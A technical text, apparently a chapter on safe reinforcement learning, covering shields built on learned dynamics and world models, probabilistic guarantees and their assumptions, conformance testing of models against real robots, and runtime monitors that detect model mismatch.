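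With an expansion factor of 1.2, halving the model's one-step error extends the look-ahead only from 13 steps to 16, and reducing the error to a tenth extends it only to 25. The braking car from the earlier sections needs 20 steps, so the engineer may do better to lower the expansion factor. A fallback controller that steers the machine back towards a planned path lowers the factor because it brings neighbouring paths closer together. With a factor of 0.9, the error bound never exceeds 0.1 m, however long the look-ahead.

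### Known physics with a learned disturbance

Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, learned only the part of the motion that physics left unexplained. They worked with quadrotors, drones with four rotors, and looked only at vertical flight. The altitude changes at the vertical speed, and the vertical speed changes at the rate

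k·u − 9.8 + k₀ + d(x),

where u is the thrust command between 0 and 1, and k and k₀ are constants. They found the constants by placing the drone on a scale and reading how much lighter it became at different thrusts. The term d(x) is the disturbance, which contains everything the other terms leave out and may depend on altitude and speed.

To learn d(x), the program subtracts the acceleration that the known terms predict from the drone's measured acceleration in flight. It fits a Gaussian process to the differences and computes a 95 per cent interval at each point on a grid of altitudes and speeds. This interval is weaker than the bound βσ(x) above. It holds for each state separately rather than for all states at once, and its coverage is 95 per cent only if the Gaussian process describes the disturbance well.

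The next step is to solve a continuous version of the safety game, in which an opponent picks the worst disturbance within the interval at every moment and the drone responds as well as it can. The solution gives each state a safety value, in effect the minimum distance from the floor or ceiling that the drone can guarantee keeping from then on. The learning agent may do anything while this value is positive. When the value reaches zero, the safety controller takes the action that raises it fastest, which near the floor is full thrust. Because the drone in this game reacts to each disturbance, errors do not accumulate as they do in a fixed 20-step prediction.

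A narrower interval gives the agent more freedom, as tighter bounds on the brakes did for the train, but it is also more likely to be wrong. Fisac and colleagues prove that the interval needs to be right only in certain states. For example, if it contains the true disturbance at every state with a safety value of 0.3 m, the safety controller can keep the value from ever dropping below 0.3 m for a drone that starts above it.

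They also added a check in case the interval is wrong where the drone is flying. Computing new safety values takes seconds or minutes, so between updates the program does something quicker, using the latest measurements to calculate the probability that the disturbance at the current state lies within the interval. This probability starts at 95 per cent and falls when the measurements come close to the interval's edge or leave it. If it drops below a threshold, the safety controller takes over until the probability recovers.

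The check guarantees only that the safety value has at least the calculated probability of not falling at that moment. A stronger version would calculate the probability that the interval is correct at every state on a line of equal safety value. The available numerical methods could handle only about 25 points at a time, which made a useful estimate difficult.

### The flights

Fisac and colleagues tested the method on real quadrotors, with a motion-capture system measuring position and speed. The quadrotors had to stay between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 m.

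In the first flight, the learning agent began in mid-air with all its settings at zero, so the drone went into free fall. The safety controller caught it just above the floor and kept intervening for about half a minute. This slowed the learning, because the agent could learn little about its own commands from movements the safety controller caused. After about 40 seconds the agent got the drone to climb, and after 60 it roughly followed the target path, which went down to 10 cm above the floor. The drone never crashed. This flight used a fixed disturbance range of ±1.5 m/s², so it is evidence for the safety controller but not for the learned interval.

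The second flight started with the same range and replaced it with learned intervals. The first, a nominal 95 per cent interval based on 10 seconds of data, was too narrow. The drone soon measured disturbances close to the interval's edge, and the confidence check compensated by repeatedly keeping the drone away from the ground. An interval based on 20 seconds of data was more accurate, and the drone went back to following its path with more freedom than it had at the start.

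In the third flight, a fan on the floor began blowing at a lighter drone after about 45 seconds. The air flowed sideways and slightly upwards and was strongest near the ground. The drone used part of its power to stay level, which disturbed its vertical motion in a way the model did not include. Without the confidence check, the drone hit the ground repeatedly, even though its safety controller allowed for an error of ±2 m/s², which had been more than enough before. With the check, the drone detected the discrepancy and stayed out of the airflow.

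Three flights show that the mechanism can work on real hardware, but they are too few to estimate how often it would fail. The fan was also a fairly easy case, since its effect increased gradually as the drone descended. A disturbance that began abruptly just above the floor would have given the check less time. The method also needed a grid over only two variables, and Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that both the Gaussian process and the safety calculation scale poorly to larger systems.

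### Looking ahead in a learned world model

When an agent sees only camera images, nobody can write equations for its environment with just one term left to learn. The whole model can instead be learned as a world model, a neural network trained on recorded experience. The network compresses observations into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how each action changes it. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) introduces latent shielding, which builds a shield on such a model. The method trains an additional output to classify latent states as safe or unsafe. Before each action, the shield samples 10 or 20 possible futures, and if too many contain an unsafe state, it tries other actions. If it finds no safe action, the agent acts at random.

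They used two kinds of task. In a grid world, the agent had to reach targets and avoid red squares, on either a fixed map or newly generated ones, and the shield looked 2 steps ahead. In the other task, a car had to drive to the edge of a cliff without going over, while its controls sometimes stuck, and the shield looked 6 steps ahead. For comparison, another agent used Giacobbe and Kroening's look-ahead shield, which consults the simulator itself. The table gives the average number of violations during training over five runs:

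| Task | No shield | Latent shield | Simulator shield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid, fixed map | 2,306 | 1,262 | 0 |
| Grid, new maps | 15,309 | 14,018 | 0 |
| Cliff, controls stick 10% of the time | 90 | 58 | 24 |
| Cliff, controls stick 50% of the time | 158 | 92 | 80 |

On new maps, the latent shield prevented only 8 per cent of violations during training. It did better after training, when violations per episode fell from 33.7 to 4.5 on new maps and from 2.25 to 0.30 on the fixed map.

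Some of the training violations happened while the shield was off. He and his colleagues turned it on gradually in the grid world and only after 60 episodes in the cliff task. An untrained network might classify every state as unsafe, which would block exploration, as the robust shields in the previous section could. They state that safety in the real environment is not guaranteed and depends on how accurately the model represents that environment.

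*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) extends the look-ahead to 30 steps. Its shield samples 512 futures of 15 steps each from a world model called DreamerV3. A separate learned estimate of future harm covers the remaining 15 steps, because the model's errors would accumulate if it were rolled out further. If too few of the sampled futures are safe, a backup policy trained only to avoid violations takes over.

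They trained agents on five Atari games for 10 million steps each. One of the unshielded agents received a penalty for violations, with a weight that adapted during training. The table gives total violations:

| Game | What the agent must avoid | No shield | Penalty | Shield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assault | Being hit, overheating the gun | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 |
| Double Dunk | Leaving the court, shooting too early | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 |
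| Enduro | Crashing the car | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 |
| Kung-Fu Master | Losing energy or a life | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 |
| Seaquest | Being hit, running out of oxygen, surfacing without a diver | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 |

The reduction ranges from 21 per cent in Enduro to 97 per cent in Kung-Fu Master. Each figure comes from a single training run, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences. In Enduro, two unshielded agents that used other learning algorithms had fewer violations than the shielded one. The shield did not lower the agents' scores. In Seaquest, the best score rose from 4,860 to 145,550, probably because avoiding danger also helps a player score.

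In continuous tasks, safety and reward conflict more. Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, used Safety Gym, a set of simulated robots that steer towards goals around forbidden areas. Used alone, the shield led to very uneven results. They suspect that the agent kept heading for the shortest route through a forbidden area while the shield kept overriding it. They therefore added a penalty to the agent's training, and compared the combination with an unshielded agent that had an adaptive penalty:

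| Task | Training frames | Violations, penalty only | Violations, shield and penalty | Return, penalty only | Return, shield and penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PointGoal1 | 1 million | 24,996 | 9,354 | 19.2 | 17.3 |
| PointGoal2 | 1.5 million | 52,157 | 29,720 | 15.8 | 10.6 |
| CarGoal1 | 1 million | 28,639 | 11,423 | 11.2 | 8.9 |

These are averages over five runs, so they are more reliable than the Atari results. But the two penalties worked differently, so we cannot tell from the comparison how much of the improvement came from the shield. Even in the best case, the shielded robot committed a violation about once every 107 frames. In a run ten times as long, training became unstable with the simple penalty but stayed steady with either of two more elaborate penalties.

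### What the probabilistic guarantee assumes

Goodall and Belardinelli do prove a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of safe futures in the sample is within ε of the true probability of staying safe, provided that the number of samples m is at least

(2/ε²) · ln(2/δ).

In the Atari experiments, ε was 0.09 and the permitted risk was 0.1. To allow for the error, the shield required a fraction of at least 1 − 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.99 of the futures to be safe, or at least 507 of the 512. According to the formula, 512 samples give only about 75 per cent confidence for each check, and 99 per cent confidence would take about 1,300 samples.

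It is easy to get more samples but much harder to meet the condition on the world model. In every state, the predicted and true distributions of the next state must differ by at most ε/n in total variation, where n is the number of steps the shield looks ahead. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For ε = 0.09 and n = 30, the limit is 0.003, so the predicted probability of any event may be off by at most 0.3 percentage points, and doubling n halves that limit.

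The 2023 paper also calculates how much data this takes when a program counts transitions between a finite number of states. With four actions, four possible next states, a limit of 0.003 and 99 per cent confidence, the program needs about 14 million tries of each action in a state, which is more than the 10 million steps in an Atari training run.

For continuous motion, the 2024 paper replaces total variation with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ, and sets the limit at ε²/(2n²). Suppose a robot's next position follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and the model has the right standard deviation but a slightly wrong average. With the same ε and n, the model's average may be off by at most 0.03 mm.

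Goodall and Belardinelli call this assumption quite strong and say that it may hold only after the agent has sufficiently explored the whole state space. They add that accuracy in the states that matter for safety may be enough. Training DreamerV3 reduces a related divergence, but this does not show that the error is below a known limit in every state. The guarantee also does not cover what happens after the shield intervenes, because the backup policy is reliable only once it has finished learning. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that there are few guarantees early in training, since all the parts start untrained.

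### Data, labor and the state of the art

The drone needed 20 seconds of flight to learn its first usable interval, and the earlier update took about 2 seconds to compute. It could learn this quickly because engineers had already supplied the equation of motion, the thrust constants and a cautious starting range. With a world model, the expert only has to say which states violate the rule. But each Atari agent trained on 40 million frames, or about 185 hours of play at 60 frames per second, and committed thousands of violations. A team with only one drone could not train this way outside a simulator.

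According to Hamel-De le Court and colleagues (2026), existing shields on learned dynamics generally lack finite-sample guarantees, which hold after a stated, limited amount of data. They mention a method that uses Gaussian processes, but its guarantee depends on the assumed kernel and on a known Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling as the system settles into a safe state, like the energy of a pendulum coming to rest. Such a function is hard to construct in practice. Their own shields have a finite-sample guarantee. The theory allows an environment with infinitely many states, but the shields still work on a finite abstraction.

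The gap is narrower for some simple kinds of continuous motion. Goodall and Belardinelli cite published results on how much data it takes to learn certain systems, such as those with linear dynamics, to a given accuracy. An engineer could use such a result to work out how much data the model needs to meet their condition with high probability. Goodall and Belardinelli give no such figure for the neural world model in their experiments.

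## Checking the model against the real environment

Any of these models can leave out something the real environment does. An expert may have forgotten it, the equations may have no term for it, or it may never have happened during the recordings. Engineers can look for these omissions before use by comparing the model with recorded runs, and during use by checking whether the model allows each new observation.

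For a model with a finite list of transitions, the first check is simple. A program replays the recordings and reports every step the model forbids. The first hand-written drone model, for example, had no gusts for a drone flying east. If gusts really affect 5 per cent of moves, the recordings need 59 eastward moves to have a 95 per cent chance of including one that contradicts the model. A thousand northward moves would reveal nothing about this gap. (The worked figures in this section are illustrative arithmetic unless a paper is named.)

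### Trace conformance and reachset conformance

Continuous measurements never match a prediction exactly, so engineers have to define what counts as a fit. *Model Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), a survey, compares the definitions in use. Trace conformance requires that the model can produce every complete sequence of outputs that the real system can produce. Reachset conformance requires only that each output lies in the model's reachable set, which contains the outputs the model can produce at that moment. Alshiekh and colleagues require a form of trace conformance, because their abstract model is an automaton that has to accept whole sequences of labels and actions.

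Suppose a drone is meant to hover at a fixed height, and its model allows a disturbance of up to w centimetres per second. In a recorded run, the drone is 2 cm too high after one second and 2 cm too low after two. With w = 2, the model is reachset-conformant for this run, since both heights lie within its reachable sets of ±2 cm after one second and ±4 cm after two. But the drone fell 4 cm in the last second, and the model can reproduce that only if w is at least 4.

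Reachset conformance is enough to show that the drone stays out of a forbidden region, but not to check a rule about sequences. With w = 2, the model satisfies the rule "never move more than 3 cm in a second", but the real drone has already broken it.

Most shields also restart their prediction after every measurement. With w = 2, a shield that measures the drone as 2 cm too high predicts that it will be between 0 and 4 cm too high a second later, but it will actually be 2 cm too low. The full definition of reachset conformance covers every starting state, so it would rule out this model, but a test covers only the recorded starting states. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, also use a stricter relation called simulation conformance. To test it, they cut each run into single steps and start each prediction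 from the measured state, which requires measuring the whole state.

The type of conformance used to fit the model makes a large difference. In the pendulum experiment, the reachable sets of models fitted for reachset conformance contained 99 per cent of new runs, but the models could not reproduce any of those runs as traces. Models fitted for simulation conformance passed all three tests in at least 99 per cent of new runs. For a simulated quadrotor, however, their reachable sets were about 1.7 times as wide as those of the reachset-conformant models, which would make a shield more restrictive.

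### Widening the bounds until every run fits

*Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021) uses reachset conformance to test a model against a physical robot. Engineers run test cases on the robot, each with a known starting state and known commands, and compute the model's reachable set for each case. The model passes if every measurement lies inside the corresponding set. If any fall outside, engineers can gradually enlarge the disturbance bounds until all the measurements fit, as Lützow and Althoff (2024) describe in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*.

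Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff find the smallest sufficient bounds in one calculation. They keep the engineer's equations and look for a list α of half-widths, one for each uncertain quantity, such as motor torque or sensor noise. The calculation is a linear program:

```
minimise    γ · α
so that     for every recorded run:   d = M β   and   |β| ≤ α at every step
```

Here d is the difference between the measured and predicted outputs, and β is a list of disturbances that would explain it. The matrix M describes how each disturbance affects later outputs, and γ how much each half-width enlarges the reachable sets. For the hovering drone under trace conformance, the disturbances must be +2 and −4, so the smallest half-width is 4. For nonlinear equations, Lützow and colleagues use a linear approximation and add a margin for its error. Most of their programs took seconds on an ordinary computer,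 although one for the quadrotor averaged 98 seconds.

Sometimes no half-widths are large enough to make the model fit the recordings. For instance, if the pendulum model allows no disturbance of the angle itself, extra uncertainty about the torque may not explain a measured jump in the angle. The engineer then knows that the model has the wrong form. But if every output has its own noise term, the program can make any model fit any recordings. A fit is then no evidence that the equations are right, though very wide bounds suggest that the model is missing something.

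### How much a clean test proves

Suppose the real environment contradicts a finished model in a fraction ε of steps. The chance of seeing no contradiction in N independent steps is (1 − ε)^N, which falls to 5 per cent when ε is about 3/N. So if N steps pass without a contradiction, an engineer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the contradiction rate is at most about 3/N. For 3,000 steps, that is about one in a thousand.

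A rate of 3/N still means about three contradictions in the next N steps, so a day of testing without any cannot rule out three the following day. Consecutive steps are also rarely independent, because a gust or a worn tyre affects many in a row. Counting whole runs as the independent items is safer, though it makes N much smaller.

The limit is higher if the engineer used the same runs to set the bounds. If the linear program chose d half-widths from N runs, the chance that more than a share ε of future runs will contradict the model is at most

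Σ C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed over i from 0 to d − 1.

With d = 1, this is (1 − ε)^N again. Increasing d to 5 raises the 95 per cent limit from about 3/N to about 9/N. For a pendulum with five half-widths, Lützow and colleagues calculate that about 1,160 runs are enough to be almost certain that at least 98 per cent of future runs will fit the model.

They also used recordings from a KUKA industrial robot. Giving every quantity its own half-width would have required at least 24 half-widths and given a weak guarantee, so they reduced the number to 7 for trace conformance. Models fitted to 200 runs covered 98 per cent of new runs on average. Each run lasted about half a second, so at this rate a robot in continuous operation would move outside its model's bounds about every 25 seconds. The percentage does not measure how far outside the bounds the robot moved, and a small excess may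 be harmless.

All these limits are guaranteed only if later runs come from the same conditions as the test runs. Lützow and colleagues say that their guarantee does not hold under changed operating conditions. For example, a thousand runs on a dry road without a contradiction do not establish a limit on the rate of contradictions on ice. Similarly, if engineers design unusually demanding tests, the percentage describes those tests rather than everyday operation.

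### A monitor derived from a proof

Because conditions can change, a program should keep checking the model during use. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives such a program from a model already proved safe. Its example is a simpler tank than the one with the heater. The controller directly sets the net flow f, between −1 and 1 litre per second, and chooses again at least every e seconds. To keep the level x from exceeding the maximum m, it may choose a flow of at most (m − x)/e.

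After each step, the monitor has to determine whether the model could have moved from the previous state to the present one. In differential dynamic logic, this condition reads "some run of the model leads from the old values to the new ones". Checking it directly would mean searching through choices and solving differential equations while the tank is filling. A theorem prover does this work in advance and simplifies the condition to arithmetic. With a plus sign marking the new values, and t for the time since the last decision, the result for the tank is:

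```
−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/e        the controller chose a permitted flow
x⁺ = x + f⁺ · t⁺           the level changed as the flow predicts
x ≥ 0  and  x⁺ ≥ 0         the level was never negative
0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ e                 the controller acted in time
```

These conditions form the model monitor, and the prover also produces a proof that the safety result applies to any step that meets them. In practice, the condition that compares the gauge reading with the prediction needs some slack, because a real gauge never agrees exactly with the prediction. Too little slack causes false alarms, and too much can hide a leak.

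A controller monitor checks only the first line, before the command reaches the valve. It can therefore reject a bad command, but it cannot detect when the water behaves differently from the model. Fulton and Platzer's shield used this kind of monitor to select safe actions.

In a simulated run, Mitsch and Platzer used both monitors on a tank whose controller acted every 2 seconds. After 4 seconds, the controller requested too much inflow, and the controller monitor replaced the command with one that drained the tank. From 12 seconds on, an extra 0.05 litres per second that the model did not include flowed in. The model monitor detected this at the next check, 2 seconds later, and started the fail-safe action in time. If the controller had been using the full permitted inflow, the tank would by then have been 0.1 litres over its limit.

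The prediction monitor addresses this delay. The engineer specifies the largest deviation from the model that might occur, and the monitor accepts a command only if no deviation up to that size can make the tank unsafe before the next check. If the deviation is at most 0.05 litres per second, the maximum permitted flow falls from (m − x)/e to (m − x)/e − 0.05. The monitor again relies on a bound that someone has to choose. Mitsch and Platzer point out that no safety guarantee is possible if the real system can differ from the model without limit.

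They generated monitors for the water tank and for models from four earlier projects. The table measures a monitor's size by the number of operations in its formula:

| Case study | Steps in the safety proof | Size of controller monitor | Size of model monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Water tank | 38 | 12 | 32 |
| Cruise control | 969 | 78 | 1,111 |
| Speed limit control | 410 | 163 | 19,850 |
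| European train control | 193 | 153 | – |
| Ground robot avoiding obstacles | 3,350 | 108 | – |

The model monitors and the train's controller monitor come from an older tool that needed much manual work and produced repetitive formulas. The newer tool generated the other four controller monitors automatically. Running a monitor takes little computation because only arithmetic remains. At a billion simple operations per second, even the largest would take about 20 microseconds. It takes more work to produce the safety proof that the method starts from and to provide a sensor for every quantity that the model changes.

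A programmer could still make a mistake when turning the formula into software. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) extended the chain of proofs down to the executable program and tested the result on ordinary robot hardware. The proofs do not establish that the physical environment matches the model, so the monitors check this during operation.

### Why a contradiction counts as a win

A shield computed from a safety game already contains part of such a monitor. The shield tracks the state of the model automaton, which leaves its acceptable states as soon as an observation contradicts the model. In the game defined by Alshiekh and colleagues, a state is safe for the agent if the specification automaton has recorded no violation or the model automaton has left its acceptable states. They call the state after a contradiction a "paradise state" because the agent has won the game whatever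 happens next.

The environment player can choose any label, including one that the model forbids. If such a choice counted as a loss for the agent, the environment could win from every state by immediately making it, and no shield would exist. Counting it as a win for the agent also fits the theorem, which guarantees safety in environments that conform to the model. The proof shows that the specification can be violated only after the environment has deviated from the model.

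In a running machine, the software should raise an alarm when the shield enters the paradise state, because the shield permits every action from then on.

Suppose the model of the water tank with the heater allows the level to rise by at most 2 litres per second, but the pipe delivers 2.5. The gauge shows whole litres, rounded down. The valve opens when the level is 93 litres, and after one second the level is 95.5. The gauge shows 95, which the model allows. After two seconds it shows 98, a rise of 3 litres in one second, and the alarm goes off. One more second of inflow would bring the level to 100.5, so the valve has to close now, even though this breaks the rule that every setting must last three seconds. The engineer must have decided beforehand that preventing a flood matters more than limiting wear.

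With luck, the alarm would have come earlier. If the same fast inflow had occurred at a level of 40, it would have shown that the model was wrong without endangering anything, provided someone was recording the alarms.

### What to do after an alarm

A fallback action is the only response that takes effect immediately. Mitsch and Platzer take theirs from the verified model, but the alarm means this model may be wrong. The fallback therefore has to work under the conditions that caused the alarm. In a drone flight where Fisac and colleagues placed a fan on the floor, landing, otherwise a sensible default, would have taken the drone into the strongest airflow. Their confidence check moved it away from the ground instead.

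The system can also switch to a more pessimistic model. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, recommend this when engineers change a part of a machine, such as a brake component. The engineers first enlarge the uncertainty set, then recalibrate it with measurements from the changed machine. For a running shield, an engineer could compute the stricter version in advance. Switching helps only if the system is still in a state that is safe under the new model. Suppose a car is driving towards a wall at 10 m/s, and its brakes turn out to deliver 4 m/s² instead of 5. It now needs 14.0 m to the wall, rather than 11.4 m, before it may accelerate again. At 14.5 m, the stricter shield can keep the car safe. At 13 m the shield has to brake at once, and at 12 m the car can no longer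 stop in time.

Könighofer and colleagues mention a milder change, in which a probabilistic shield can lower its risk threshold during operation. The shield then becomes more cautious about dangers in the model, but it still assigns zero risk to any outcome the model leaves out.

Relearning can restore some of the agent's freedom, but it takes time. About 300 independent runs without a contradiction are needed to bring the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the contradiction rate down to 1 per cent, and something else has to keep the system safe during those runs. A shield with several candidate models, such as Fulton and Platzer's, can discard the refuted ones much faster. A program that widens its bounds after every contradiction may also treat a single faulty reading as real behaviour and stay too cautious. Könighofer and colleagues note that a learning algorithm's convergence guarantee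 carries over to shielded learning only if the shield's restrictions stay fixed, so replacing the shield during training can void the guarantee.

A person can recognise causes that none of the models include, such as a blocked sensor or a spilled liquid. But a car at 10 m/s travels 50 metres in the five seconds a person might need to understand the situation. Handing control directly to a person suits slow processes better, such as filling a large tank. In a fast system, it makes more sense to use the fallback first and then have a person decide whether to restart, widen the model or collect new data.

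None of these responses helps if the first observation that contradicts the model is the accident itself. The drone without eastward gusts in its model may meet its first one next to a building, and the error and the crash then appear in the same step of the recording. Mitsch and Platzer explain that checking the safety rule itself during operation has the same weakness, because by the time the check fails, the tank has already overflowed.

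Even an earlier alarm may come too late to prevent harm. If the car with the weak brakes accelerates too close to the wall, the monitor can detect the weakness only once the car starts braking. The fallback is to brake fully, which the car is already doing, so it still hits the wall. A short, hard test of the brakes further from the wall would have revealed the problem while there was still room to stop. Where harm is irreversible, engineers need to deliberately expose such mismatches between the model and the environment in safe places, or use bounds wide enough to keep the system safe even if the monitor doesn't detect them.

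### When the observation map is wrong

All these checks compare the model with what the sensors report. If the observation map is wrong, the shield looks up the wrong state in a correct model, and the checks often find no mismatch. With the gauge that always reads 2 litres low, the readings rise and fall as the model allows, so a conformance test passes and the monitor raises no alarm, even though the shield can let the tank overflow. Lützow and colleagues state that when measurements are noisy, their method's guarantees apply to the measured values, not the true ones. Their guarantees for robots apply to signals that they had filtered to remove fast variations.

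Sudden errors are easier to detect. A gauge reading that drops by 10 litres in a second contradicts the tank's model. Losing sight of a pedestrian for one frame also contradicts a vision system's environment model, but only if the model rules out pedestrians vanishing. A very conservative model might allow people to appear and disappear anywhere, because a parked van could hide them, and the faulty observation would then be consistent with the model. Allowing more behaviour in a model makes the shield more cautious but also makes sensor errors harder to detect.

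If a vision system never detects a pedestrian, its output may not contradict the model until the collision, because any reasonable model allows for an empty road. The shield then lets the car accelerate, as it should on an empty road. Finding this error takes a second source of information, such as a laser scanner or hand-labelled scenes.

The engineer can allow for a gauge's largest known error. If the true level may be up to 2 litres above the reading, the shield forbids opening the valve at readings above 91 instead of 93. More generally, the observation map can return every state that fits the reading, and the shield can permit only actions that are safe in all of them. This is too restrictive with a camera, because allowing for an unseen pedestrian everywhere would keep the car from driving.

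The alternative is to measure how often the vision system misses someone and accept a small risk. If it makes no mistake in 3,000 independent labelled scenes, its miss rate is at most about one in a thousand, with 95 per cent confidence. A car that encounters 100 pedestrians a day could still miss one every ten days. Using several camera frames reduces this risk less than it would if the errors were independent, because a dark coat that confuses the system in one frame will probably confuse it in the next.
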